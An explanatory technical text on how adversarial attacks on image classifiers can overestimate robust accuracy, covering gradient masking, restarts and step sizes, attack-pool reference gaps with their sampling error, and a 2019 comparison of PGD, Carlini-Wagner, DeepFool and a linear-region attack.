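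This fault shows up as a loss or gradient at or near zero on images where the attack failed. Pintor and colleagues' first indicator detects gradients that are zero or that the software cannot compute. A tester can also rerun the attack with a logit loss and see whether accuracy drops. But logit losses can fail too. APGD's usual one divides the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. On a defence whose logits were often nearly equal, the attack left accuracy at 20% with this loss and 2% with cross-entropy. Running the attack with both losses protects against either fault.

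### Local maxima and the restart rule

An attack can also fail when gradients are nonzero. PGD may end at a local maximum of the loss where the classifier is still correct, even though a higher maximum elsewhere in the ball is an adversarial example.

Let p be the probability that one random start leads to an adversarial example. A single start misses with probability 1 − p. The starts are independent, so n starts all miss with probability

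(1 − p)ⁿ.

In the one-dimensional example, each start succeeds with probability p = 0.25, so ten starts all fail only 5.6% of the time. If p = 0.001, 1,000 starts all fail 37% of the time, and 10,000 starts all fail in about one run out of 22,000. A tester needs about 3/p starts to find an adversarial example with 95% probability when p is small. After 100 failed starts, a success probability of 3% per start is still plausible.

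Measured robust accuracy can seem to settle long before it has, because p, the chance that one start of the attack finds an adversarial example, varies between images. Suppose half the images in a test set have p = 0.25, the other half have p = 0.001, and none is robust. The expected robust accuracy is 87% after one start, 49% after 20 and 45% after 100. A tester might stop at 100 starts, because the last 80 lowered the figure by only four points. After 1,000 starts it would be 18%, and after 10,000 almost zero.

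Logit pairing shows how much this can matter. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) trained networks to give similar logits to paired images. Adversarial logit pairing pairs each image with its adversarial example, and they reported that it raised accuracy under PGD on ImageNet from 1.5% to 27.9%. Clean logit pairing uses pairs of unmodified images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. Both take less computation because they need no adversarial examples during training.

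Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, retrained networks with these methods and attacked them with PGD. On 1,000 MNIST images, with a budget of 76.5 levels out of 255, they measured these robust accuracies:

| Training method | 40 steps of 2.55 levels, 1 start | 200 steps of 50 levels, 1 start | 200 steps of 50 levels, 10,000 starts |
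|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

For logit squeezing, larger steps and more iterations lowered measured robust accuracy by 31.6 percentage points, and restarts lowered it by another 34. Restarts also lowered the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy by 4.7 points, so they are needed for more than just broken defences. The strongest attack takes up to 2 million iterations per image. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 16 levels, a short default run left logit squeezing with 27.0% robust accuracy, and 100 starts were enough to reduce that to 1.7%.

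Mosbach and colleagues also plotted the final loss of all 10,000 runs for individual images. Mądry and colleagues had found that the local maxima around an image have very similar loss values. On the network trained with clean logit pairing, however, the attack reached a high loss on some images only from a good starting point. A wide spread of final losses across restarts therefore suggests that the attack needs more restarts.

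Adversarial logit pairing did better than the two methods that need less computation. Without any other adversarial training, it kept 88.9% accuracy on MNIST against an attack with 10,000 starts, about as much as adversarial training. The ImageNet result did not hold up. Mosbach and colleagues note that Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye cut the accuracy of an ImageNet network trained this way to 0.6%.

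### Steps that are too small, too few or too large

PGD cannot cross the ball if its step size times the number of iterations is less than 2ε, as with the seven-step attack on CIFAR-10. The 40 steps of 2.55 levels in the table are also too few, since they cover 102 levels and the ball is 153 levels wide. If the product is less than ε, a run that starts at the input cannot reach the edge.

If a single-step attack beats PGD, that is a sign that PGD is missing adversarial examples. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, saw this with tables of network traffic data rather than images. They attacked a small neural network with ten steps of PGD and averaged its accuracy over perturbation budgets from 0 to 0.3, so a lower score means a stronger attack.

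| Attack | Step size | Farthest reach | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Full budget | 0.3 | 0.713 |
| PGD | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| PGD | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.761 |
| PGD | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.724 |
| PGD | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.679 |
| PGD | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.674 |

PGD was weaker than FGSM at the three step sizes too small for ten steps to cover a distance of 0.3, and stronger at the two that were large enough. Rajhans and Khawarev attribute PGD's weaker results to projection at small budgets and regard them as specific to rescaled tabular data. The limited distance PGD can move is a simpler explanation, and the same arithmetic applies to images.

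Even when PGD can move far enough to reach an adversarial example, it may need many steps because the gradient keeps changing direction. Lee and Chandrakasan trained one network with an increasingly strong penalty on large weights and another with no penalty. Against five iterations of PGD with an l2 budget of 0.5, the first network kept 7.11% accuracy and the second 0.12%. After 100 iterations, the first network's accuracy was below 0.1%, so the penalty had delayed the attack without making the network robust.

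When an attack run stops too early, its loss is usually still improving. Pintor and colleagues track the best loss so far and flag incomplete optimisation when the last ten iterations contribute at least 1% of the total improvement. This check would not flag the one-dimensional example, where the loss never changes.

PGD can also miss adversarial examples because its steps are too large. Suppose it can change a pixel by up to 8 levels, in steps of 2. The loss is highest at a change of 3 levels, and only changes between 2.5 and 3.5 produce an adversarial example. Starting from zero, PGD moves to 2 and then alternates between 4 and 2, so it never finds one. Steps of 1 level would have reached 3.

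Doldo and colleagues observed such cycles on networks from RobustBench, always at the edge of the ball. Many cycles alternate between two points, but cycles of four or more points were much more common on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than on ImageNet. In one run of 1,000 iterations, the cycle began only after 845.

If PGD gets stuck in a cycle, where it keeps returning to the same points, the image may still have an adversarial example. PGD left the CIFAR-10 network at 59.61% robust accuracy. Restarting from a random point after each cycle lowered the figure to 59.34%, and APGD lowered it to 58.38%, so at least 1.23% of the test images were vulnerable even though PGD had failed on them. Testers can detect a cycle by checking for repeated points, and can respond by using smaller steps, a new starting point or an attack that reduces its own step size.

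### DeepFool's linear step and Carlini-Wagner's constant

DeepFool relies on the gradient's length as well as its direction, so a nearly flat region can send it much too far. If the margin in the one-dimensional example instead falls with a slope of 0.1 up to s = 0.5 and a slope of 4 after that, the boundary is at 0.5 + 0.95/4, or about 0.74. At the input, DeepFool estimates the distance as 1/0.1 = 10. If nothing limits the shift, it jumps there, finds a wrong label and stops. The returned distance is more than 13 times the minimal one, so at ε = 1 the tester counts a vulnerable image as robust.

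The linear estimate can also pick the wrong class, since the boundary it places nearest to the input may not be the nearest. Bisection between the original image and DeepFool's result tests for overshooting and takes little computation. If the label changes much closer to the original, the linear approximation was poor, and the closer point is a better adversarial example. This test cannot find a nearer boundary in another direction.

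Carlini-Wagner depends on the search over c. In the original one-dimensional example, start the attack at s = 0.6, on the slope, where it minimises

s² + c · (1 − 4(s − 0.5)).

The slope of this function is 2s − 4c. With c = 0.35, the search settles at s = 0.7, short of the boundary at 0.75. With c = 0.2, it moves back to the flat part, where only the distance term acts, and returns to the input. It reaches the boundary only if c is above 0.375. An attack that tries only smaller values of c therefore fails, even though its starting point was good.

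The search for c may have failed if it ends at the lowest or highest value allowed, or if the distance shrinks when the tester adds search steps. On real networks, this fault can be hard to separate from others. Brendel and colleagues tuned both Carlini-Wagner and their own attack on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, and found a median l2 distance of 3.24 with Carlini-Wagner and 1.15 with their own. Carlini-Wagner can therefore end far from the minimum, but the comparison does not isolate c as the cause.

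### Returning the last point instead of the best

PGD maximises a loss, and a higher loss does not always mean a wrong prediction. Suppose a ten-class classifier gives the true class probability 0.30 and another class 0.40. The prediction is wrong and the cross-entropy is 1.20. A further step might lower the true class to 0.25 and spread the rest evenly, at about 0.083 for each other class. The loss rises to 1.39, but the prediction is correct again.

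An attack can find an adversarial example and then move to a point that the classifier labels correctly. An implementation that returns only the last point would report this as a failure. Pintor and colleagues found this fault in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. Their indicator, silent success, flags an image when the classifier labels the last point correctly but mislabelled an earlier one. On one defence with very irregular gradients, it flagged 23% of the images. Stopping at the first success or returning the best point found fixes the fault.

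### Randomness and non-differentiable parts

Some defences add a component that prevents the attack from computing a useful gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) calls such gradients obfuscated and distinguishes three forms. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because of a non-differentiable operation or numerical error. Stochastic gradients vary because the classifier makes random choices. Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence chains together so many computations that the gradient becomes too small or too large to use.

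"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, leaving out those with formal guarantees. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, within the limits set in each defence's own paper.

Thermometer encoding is an example of shattering. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten positions, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change in the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues used a technique they named Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which keeps the real encoding in the forward pass but replaces it with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. If a defence g changes an image only slightly, so that g(x) ≈ x, the simplest version of BPDA treats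 the derivative of g as 1 and uses the classifier's gradient at g(x).

Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. BPDA reduced it to 30%, less than adversarial training achieves alone. In the original evaluation, adversarial examples made on a different network had already lowered accuracy to 67%. This was a warning sign, because an attack without access to the defended network's gradients had beaten one with full access.

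For random defences, Athalye and colleagues average the gradient over many random draws, a method called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). The average of the gradients is the gradient of the average output, so the attack can optimize a stable function. One defence randomly resized and padded each ImageNet picture. Its designers' strongest attack, which used a small fixed set of resizing and padding patterns, left 32.8% accuracy. EOT reduced this to 0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten trials.

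Unstable predictions are a sign of a random or very noisy classifier. Pintor and colleagues' indicator compares the loss at an image with the loss at 100 random points within an l2 distance of 0.001, and flags instability if the average relative change is at least 10%. Another test replaces the gradient with random noise, as *Keep It Real* (2025) does for a defence that compresses images before classification. The attack worked about as well with noise as with the real gradient, which indicates that the gradient held little useful information.

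Ordinary networks also have non-differentiable points, because each ReLU switches on or off and each max-pooling unit passes on only its largest input. On one CIFAR-10 network, Lee and Chandrakasan found that an FGSM step of 8/255 switched 7.73% of the ReLUs and changed 20.60% of the max-pooling choices. The gradient at the original image does not account for these changes, so it is out of date at the new point. Replacing these functions with smooth ones in the backward pass lowered accuracy under FGSM by up to 10 percentage points, but under PGD by less than one. PGD is affected much less because it takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

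### Re-evaluations guided by the indicators

Two more indicators detect faults that appear only after an attack has run. The first, transfer failure, applies to attacks run on a substitute for the defended classifier, and fires if the resulting example fools the substitute but not the defended classifier. The second, unconstrained attack failure, fires if the attack still fails with no limit on ε.

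Pintor and colleagues repeated the original evaluations of seven defences on 100 images each, used the indicators to decide how to fix the attacks, and ran them again.

| Defence | Main faults in the original attack | Original robust accuracy | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Saturated loss | 95% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest activations | Noisy gradients, last point returned, too few iterations | 67% | 9% |
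| Random input transformations | Noisy gradients, last point returned, too few iterations | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble of diverse networks | Only ten iterations | 48% | 0% |
| Detector of adversarial examples | Tiny gradients used without rescaling, too few iterations | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Attack on the network without the compression | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection, which can refuse to classify | Attack trapped in the "reject" class, too few iterations | 75% | 3% |

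The JPEG case also shows a limit of DeepFool, which stops just past the undefended network's decision boundary, where a slight change from compression can restore the correct label. Pintor and colleagues replaced it with PGD, which moves the input further into the wrong class, and approximated the compression with BPDA.

Most of these evaluations were already known to be wrong, so the experiment tests whether the indicators detect known faults. No indicator fired on the two control networks, one undefended and one adversarially trained. Automatic step sizes alone did not fix every evaluation. Under the better of two APGD versions, robust accuracy was still 28% for k-winners-take-all and 51% for JPEG compression, and these defences needed attacks adapted to them.

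The results are harder to interpret for six further defences, most of them from RobustBench. The indicator for unconstrained failure flagged between two and ten of the ten images tested on each defence, and Pintor and colleagues concluded that these evaluations were unreliable. The failures show that the attack's search can get stuck, but they do not show that the reported robust accuracy at 8/255 is wrong, because the flagged images may have no adversarial example within that distance.

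### Checks before accepting a result

The first check is to raise ε until robust accuracy reaches zero. Carlini and colleagues advise this, and regard failure to reach zero as a sign that the tester has applied the attack incorrectly. In the l-infinity norm, ε = 0.5 can already reveal a failed attack, because every ball then contains the same uniform grey image. The classifier gives that image only one label, so with ten equally common classes true robust accuracy cannot exceed 10%.

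Checking several budgets is useful because a masked network can pass at one and fail at the next. In the ballot experiments, APGD with cross-entropy reduced one network to 0% accuracy at 64/255 but left it with 45.3% at 255/255. Any rise in accuracy as the budget grows proves that the attack missed adversarial examples.

Some ways of computing the curve hide such a rise. *When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026), a study of quantum attention models, automates four checks: PGD must succeed at a very large budget, produce a higher loss than a random perturbation, and do at least as well as a black-box attack, and the loss must not fall as the budget grows. All 50 cases passed, but the last check could not fail because its curve carries the best result from smaller budgets over to larger ones. In the separate PGD runs, the loss did not rise steadily in 5 of 40 cases.

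The second check is to double the number of iterations and confirm that robust accuracy stays the same. If it falls, the original attack stopped too early. The attack may still be stuck even if accuracy holds steady, as in the one-dimensional example or a PGD cycle, so the tester should also increase the number of restarts and try other step sizes. A smooth loss curve can't replace these checks, because *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) found similar average loss curves under PGD for small, adversarially trained networks with substantially different robust accuracies.

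The third check compares the attack with a black-box attack, which uses only the classifier's outputs. A white-box attack also uses the gradients, so it should do at least as well. Random sampling is the simplest black-box attack. In the one-dimensional example, adversarial examples fill one eighth of the ball, so 30 random points miss them all only 2% of the time, while PGD started from the input always fails. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points in each ball. On real images, adversarial examples usually fill a far smaller share of the ball, so stronger black-box attacks are needed.

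SPSA, a common gradient-free attack, estimates the gradient from changes in the loss under random perturbations. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares it with PGD on several types of classifier and finds gradient masking in one, Laplace RFC. It concludes that the others do not mask gradients, because PGD was stronger than SPSA on them. That conclusion is too firm, since SPSA used only 16 samples per gradient estimate and may have been too weak to expose masking.

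Mosbach and colleagues' results show that a black-box check can miss a large overestimate of robust accuracy, even with 8,192 samples. On the logit-squeezing network, SPSA left 54.1% accuracy and default PGD left 70.6%, so the check correctly showed that the default attack was too weak. After the researchers increased PGD's steps and iterations, a single start left 39.0%. PGD then passed the check because it left lower accuracy than SPSA, but 10,000 restarts showed that the single start still overestimated robust accuracy by at least 34 points.

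## Measuring an attack's gap to the best of all attacks

Comparing two attacks shows which is weaker, but both may greatly overestimate the true robust accuracy. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran the four parts of AutoAttack separately on each network they tested: APGD with cross-entropy; targeted APGD, which aims at nine wrong classes in turn; FAB, which steps towards a linearised boundary; and Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. On one CIFAR-10 network, APGD with cross-entropy left 89.48% accuracy and Square Attack left 35.82%. Square Attack's figure was more than 53 points lower but still far too high, because targeted APGD and FAB each reduced accuracy to 0%.

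The ranking of attacks also varies between classifiers. FAB was the strongest of the four on one CIFAR-10 network, but on a k-winners-take-all network it failed on every image that Square Attack or APGD could break. Square Attack was usually the weakest on CIFAR-10, but no other attack beat it on any of nine MNIST networks. Carlini and colleagues explain that each attack relies on different assumptions about the classifier, so none is strongest everywhere. Testers therefore compare each attack with the best result from a pool of attacks, in place of the unknown true robust accuracy.

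### The procedure

1. Fix the classifier, the test images, the norm and the list of budgets.
2. Run every attack in the pool on every image that the classifier labels correctly. Count the mislabelled images as broken for all attacks.
3. For each attack and image, save the best input found. Record success or failure for a fixed-budget attack and the distance for a minimum-norm attack, with an infinite distance for a failure.
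4. Classify each saved input again, check that its pixel values are legal, and measure its distance from the original. Remove any success that does not hold up.
5. Compute each attack's robust accuracy at each budget, and form the best-of-all reference from the pool.
6. Subtract the reference from each attack's robust accuracy. The difference, in percentage points, is the overestimation gap.

Step 2 takes more computation than an ordinary robustness evaluation, in which a tester can skip images that an earlier attack has broken. Here the tester must run every attack on every image, because skipping an image would hide whether the later attacks fail on it.

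For step 3, Cinà and colleagues wrap the classifier in code that saves the best adversarial example an attack finds, whatever the attack returns. They also label each image with a hash, a short code computed from its contents. This lets them match results for the same image even if two attacks process the images in a different order, and an altered copy of the dataset will not match.

Step 4 matters more for a pool than for a single attack, because one faulty attack can spoil the reference for all the others. If a bug lets one attack exceed the budget and it seems to break every image, the reference falls to 0%, and every other attack's gap equals the full robust accuracy measured with that attack. The check should use the saved input, after any rounding to whole pixel levels.

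### Two references

The pool's best result can mean two things. Let Rₐ(ε) be the robust accuracy that attack a reaches at budget ε. The lowest single-attack reference is the smallest of these figures:

R_single(ε) = minimum of Rₐ(ε) over all attacks a in the pool.

Croce and colleagues used this reference in their 2019 comparison of PGD, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool. The per-image reference instead counts an image as vulnerable if any attack in the pool breaks it:

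R_image(ε) = share of images that no attack in the pool breaks within ε.

Cinà and colleagues used this one, computed from the smallest distance that any attack found for each image.

Take five images that the classifier labels correctly and three attacks, P, Q and R:

| | P | Q | R | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | broken | – | – | broken |
| Image 2 | broken | broken | – | broken |
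| Image 3 | – | broken | – | broken |
| Image 4 | – | – | broken | broken |
| Image 5 | – | – | – | – |
| Robust accuracy | 60% | 60% | 80% | 20% |
| Gap to the lowest single attack (60%) | 0 | 0 | 20 | |
| Gap to the per-image reference (20%) | 40 | 40 | 60 | |

P shows no gap when compared with the lowest robust accuracy from any single attack, although it missed two of the four images that the pool proved vulnerable. The per-image reference reveals those misses. It is never higher than the single-attack reference, because it counts as broken every image that the best single attack breaks and possibly more. It is therefore at least as close to the true robust accuracy.

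At a given budget, switching references changes every attack's gap by the same amount, here 40 points, so the ranking of the attacks stays the same. A ranking by average gap over several budgets or networks also stays the same. A ranking by largest gap can change, because the difference between the references varies across networks and budgets.

Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, shows how far apart the two references can be. Suppose there are n images and n attacks, where each attack breaks only one image and no two attacks break the same one. Robust accuracy is then 1 − 1/n under every attack, so the lowest single-attack reference is also 1 − 1/n, while the per-image reference is 0%. With n = 100, the references are 99% and 0%.

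The two references are usually close in practice, as Carlini and colleagues also observe. In Croce and Hein's results for 46 networks without random components, the references were less than one point apart on 41. The largest difference was 2.17 points, on a CIFAR-10 network where robust accuracy was 29.10% under the best single attack and 26.93% under all four together. On the five networks where the references differed by more than one point, the strongest and weakest attacks were at least 25 points apart. The choice of reference thus matters most when the attacks' results differ widely, though the references can be close even then.

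Goodfellow recommends the per-image figure for reporting a classifier's robustness, as do Carlini and colleagues. Its drawback is that a tester needs a record for every image, whereas the lowest single-attack reference can come from a published table of robust accuracies. The tester can also use the record to find images on which a gradient-free attack succeeds and a gradient-based attack fails, which Carlini and colleagues advise examining for signs of gradient masking.

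If a classifier makes random choices, an input that fools it once may not fool it again. Goodfellow suggests choosing, for each image, the attack input that does best on average over several calls to the classifier. Averaging over a few calls still favours inputs that happened to do well on those calls, so the tester should score the chosen inputs on new calls. Otherwise, the reference will be too low.

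### The mean and the largest gap

A comparison normally covers several networks and budgets, so each attack has a gap for every combination of the two. For each dataset, Croce and colleagues tested three networks at five budgets each and reported the mean and the largest of each attack's 15 gaps. They wanted to see whether an attack did well only on particular networks, datasets or training methods.

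Croce and Hein's results show why the mean alone is not enough. Their figures for 25 CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 give the following gaps to the per-image reference, in percentage points:

| Attack | Median gap | Mean gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted APGD | 0.03 | 0.51 | 4.26 |
| FAB | 0.56 | 3.15 | 57.87 |
| APGD with cross-entropy | 2.95 | 12.70 | 89.48 |
| Square Attack | 10.11 | 18.04 | 71.17 |

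FAB's mean gap of 3.15 points describes none of the 25 networks well, because its gap was at most 2.54 points on 24 of them and 57.87 points on the other. Someone who tests a new defence with FAB alone will probably get a good estimate, but could report a robust accuracy of 58% for a network whose true value is below 1%. The largest gap shows this risk more clearly than the mean, which summarises the attack's overall performance.

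The mean gap depends on which budgets are chosen. Adding a budget of zero, or one so large that every attack reaches 0%, lowers the mean even though the attack hasn't improved. A score over the whole robustness curve, like the one in AttackBench, avoids picking individual budgets.

The largest gap comes from a single network and budget, so testing more of them can raise it but never lower it. Targeted APGD's largest gap in the table is 4.26 points. On the k-winners-take-all network, which Croce and Hein tested at a budget of 0.031, the attack left 32.34% accuracy, 13.84 points above the per-image reference of 18.50%. A report of a largest gap should therefore state how many networks and budgets it covers, and which network and budget produced it.

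### Dependence on the pool

Suppose the tester adds an attack S to the earlier example, and S breaks only image 5. The per-image reference falls from 20% to 0%, and the gaps of P, Q and R grow to 60, 60 and 80 points. The lowest single-attack reference stays at 60%, because accuracy under S alone is 80%. Adding an attack can never raise either reference, so a larger pool either brings the gaps closer to the attacks' true overestimates or leaves them unchanged.

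A new attack can lower a classifier's robust accuracy well below the figure from even a large and varied pool of attacks. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) used attacks based on gradients, the classifier's scores, its decisions and examples transferred from other networks. For an MNIST network trained against l-infinity attacks, taking the best of 11 attacks on each image gave a robust accuracy of 35% at an l2 budget of 1.5. Croce and colleagues later reduced the same network's robust accuracy to 25.8% with one new attack. If both figures came from the same images, every gap measured against the 35% would have been at least 9.2 points too small.

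Similar attacks can also miss the same adversarial examples. In the one-dimensional example, if the pool were PGD, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, all started at the input, the per-image reference would be 100% and each attack's gap would be zero, although the true robust accuracy is 0%. Adding a fourth attack that follows the gradient from the same point would not change these numbers, because the gradient there is zero.

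The number of attacks in a pool is therefore a poor guide to its quality. For example, Carlini and colleagues point out that running both PGD and the basic iterative method adds little, because the two are nearly the same apart from PGD's random start. The pool of Cinà and colleagues contains 102 implementations, all gradient-based and many of them versions of the same attack. Scionis and colleagues, whose 2026 pool also uses only gradient-based attacks, acknowledge that it does not faithfully evaluate defences that obfuscate gradients. On such defences, an attack's gap may be small only because every attack in the pool failed.

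An attack with a large gap can still be useful to the pool. In the example with P, Q and R, attack R has the largest gap, but it is the only one that breaks image 4. Without R, the per-image reference would be 40% instead of 20%. P and Q also each break one image that no other attack breaks, so all three are equally valuable to the pool despite their different gaps.

The tester must also decide what counts as one attack. Goodfellow points out that n random restarts of the same attack can be treated as n attacks. This choice doesn't affect the per-image reference, which combines the restarts either way, but it can change the lowest single-attack reference, because ten restarts combined may break more images than the best single restart. A tester who wants to judge PGD with ten restarts should combine the restarts before comparing the attack with the rest of the pool.

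Published gaps go out of date because the reference changes with the pool. Cinà and colleagues store the distances for every image so that, when someone submits a new attack, they can replace the reference distance wherever the new attack's distance is smaller and recompute the scores of all earlier attacks without running them again. Scionis and colleagues fix and release their pool so that later results have a common reference. Gaps from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same pool, classifiers, images and budgets.

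### Sampling error

If a tester cares only about the images in a fixed test set, the gap is a count and has no sampling error. Usually the tester wants to know what the gap would be on other images of the same kind, and the sampling error of that estimate depends on the number of images tested.

For the per-image reference, each image adds either 1 or 0 to the gap. It adds 1 if the attack failed and another attack in the pool succeeded, and 0 otherwise. The gap g, written as a fraction, is the average of these values over n images, so its standard error is

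√( g(1 − g) / n ).

For a gap of 5 points on 500 images, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 500) = 0.0097, or about 1 point. An approximate 95% interval runs from 3.1 to 6.9 points.

The error is this small because both robust accuracies come from the same images. If an attack left 50% accuracy on one set of 500 images and the reference was 45% on a different set of 500, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.2 points, and the same 5-point gap could easily be due to chance.

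The formula gives zero when the gap is zero, which is misleading. If an attack missed none of the images that the pool broke among n, a true gap of up to about 3/n is still plausible at the 95% level. The number of images varies widely between comparisons:

| Images | Comparison | Standard error of a 5-point gap | Plausible gap after observing 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Croce and colleagues, large networks | 2.2 points | up to 3 points |
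| 500 | Croce and colleagues, other networks | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | Scionis and colleagues | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 5,000 | Cinà and colleagues, ImageNet | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | Cinà and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 0.03 |

A gap to the lowest single attack has a larger error, because an image can count in either direction. Let b be the share of images that only the best single attack breaks, and c the share that only the attack under test breaks. The gap is b − c, and its standard error is

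√( (b + c − (b − c)²) / n ).

With b = 8% and c = 3%, the gap is again 5 points, but on 500 images the standard error is 1.5 points. When several attacks are about equally strong, the one with the lowest robust accuracy is lowest partly because of which images were chosen, so the gaps of the others are slightly too large on average.

The largest gap has a similar upward bias, since the maximum of 15 uncertain gaps tends to exceed the largest true gap. If a tester used the same images at every budget, the 15 gaps are not independent. The correct method is then to average each image's contributions over all networks and budgets, and compute the standard error of the mean gap from those image averages.

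Some variation remains however many images the tester uses. An attack with random starts may break different images on a second run, and a tester can measure this variation by repeating the attack with new random seeds. Results also vary between networks, so gaps measured on three networks are weak evidence of how an attack will do on a fourth that was trained differently, even if the tester measures each gap on 10,000 images.

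## What the 2019 comparison of the three baselines found

Croce and colleagues measured how far PGD, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool overestimate robust accuracy, and added a new attack of their own to the comparison. On one MNIST network with an l2 budget of 2.0, the best of the three baselines reduced accuracy to 53.6%, while the new attack reduced it to 3.2%. The gap was far smaller on most other networks. Another attack, published later in 2019, showed that the new attack had also overestimated the MNIST network's robustness.

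### The linear-region attack

A ReLU network divides the input space into regions and is affine (linear plus a constant) on each one. The region around an input y consists of the inputs that turn on the same ReLUs as y. Within it, active ReLUs pass their inputs through unchanged and inactive ones output 0, so every logit is an affine function of the pixel values. Each ReLU stays on or off as long as a linear inequality holds, so the region is a polytope, a shape with flat sides.

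Finding the smallest l2 change within one region is a tractable problem. The attack looks for the point z closest to the original image x at which a wrong class's logit reaches the true class's logit:

minimise ‖z − x‖₂² subject to Az ≤ b and 0 ≤ z ≤ 1.

A and b contain the inequalities that define the region, plus one for the wrong label. The problem is a convex quadratic program, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. For the l1 norm (the sum of the absolute entries) and the l-infinity norm, it becomes a linear program.

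The one-dimensional example that defeated all three baselines shows the advantage. Its margin can be written as

m(s) = 1 − 4 · max(0, s − 0.5),

which is a network with a single ReLU and two regions. For s ≤ 0.5 the margin is always 1, so the program has no solution. For s ≥ 0.5 the program is to minimise s² subject to 1 − 4(s − 0.5) ≤ 0, and its solution is s = 0.75, the exact minimal perturbation. The zero gradient at the input does not matter once the attack examines the second region.

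A real network has far too many regions to check them all, so the attack samples them:

1. For each of several wrong classes, take the closest training image that the network puts in that class. Bisect the line between it and x to find a misclassified point close to the boundary.
2. Sample a point near the best adversarial example so far and determine which region contains it.
3. If the region is new, solve its quadratic program.
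4. If the solution is an adversarial example closer to x, keep it.
5. Return to step 2 until the number of samples reaches a set limit.

Sampling concentrates near the current best point. Each sample's distance from that point is the length of the current perturbation times Xᵞ, where X is a random number between 0 and 1. With γ = 6, the value used for MNIST, half of the samples are no farther from the point than 1/64 of the perturbation's length.

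The attack solves each program through its dual, a maximisation problem whose value never exceeds the minimum of the original. If the best adversarial example so far is at distance 2, the solver can abandon the region as soon as the dual shows that every feasible point in it is farther away. The solver also never needs to store the matrix A, because forward and backward passes through the network compute the products of A with a vector. For the study's CIFAR-10 networks, with more than 375,000 units and 3,072 pixel values, A would have over 1.1 billion entries.

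The solver stops after 500 steps, so its answer is approximate. The attack therefore runs the network on each answer and, if the label is still correct, tries a point slightly farther in the same direction. It records only points that the network mislabels, so the robust accuracy it reports is a valid upper bound on the true value.

Croce and colleagues call the method gradient-free because it does not follow the gradient of a loss. Unlike SPSA and Square Attack, it is still a white-box attack, because it requires information about which ReLUs are active. An earlier version ran on the CPU and handled only small networks. Croce and Hein (2018) reported in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* that this version beat Carlini-Wagner in 17 of 18 experiments, by at most 9% in relative terms. The 2019 version runs on a graphics processor and is about a thousand times faster.

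### The design of the comparison

The main experiment used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and German Traffic Sign, a set of road-sign pictures in 43 classes. For each dataset, Croce and colleagues attacked a plainly trained network and two adversarially trained ones, one against l2 perturbations and the other against l-infinity perturbations. All attacks used l2 perturbations, including those on the networks trained against l-infinity.

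| Dataset | l2 training budget | l-infinity training budget | Region attack, per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 | 0.3 | 5 starts, up to 500 regions each |
| Traffic signs | 0.5 | 4/255 | 15 starts, up to 500 regions each |
| CIFAR-10 | 80/255 | 4/255 | 3 starts, up to 400 regions each |

The researchers tested each network at five perturbation limits ε on the first 500 test images. PGD took 40 steps of size ε/4, from either 1 or 10,000 random starts. They chose 10,000 because Mosbach and colleagues had needed that many to break logit pairing. Carlini-Wagner used 40 search steps for the constant c, with either 10,000 or 100,000 iterations, and DeepFool ran once.

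The reference was the lowest robust accuracy of any single attack, including the region attack. The gaps, in percentage points, were:

| Attack | MNIST mean | MNIST largest | Signs mean | Signs largest | CIFAR-10 mean | CIFAR-10 largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1 start | 23.67 | 78.0 | 3.61 | 16.0 | 6.93 | 22.8 |
| PGD, 10,000 starts | 10.11 | 50.4 | 2.37 | 12.6 | 5.15 | 20.4 |
| Carlini-Wagner, 10,000 iterations | 17.01 | 62.0 | 1.77 | 4.4 | 0.45 | 1.8 |
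| Carlini-Wagner, 100,000 iterations | 16.81 | 61.2 | 1.72 | 4.2 | 0.37 | 1.8 |
| DeepFool | 31.35 | 90.0 | 6.43 | 11.4 | 8.12 | 12.2 |
| Region attack | 0.51 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 1.4 |

PGD with 10,000 starts had the smallest gaps of the three baselines on MNIST, and Carlini-Wagner had the smallest on traffic signs and CIFAR-10. DeepFool had the largest mean gap on all three datasets, but its largest gap on traffic signs and CIFAR-10 was smaller than that of PGD with 10,000 starts.

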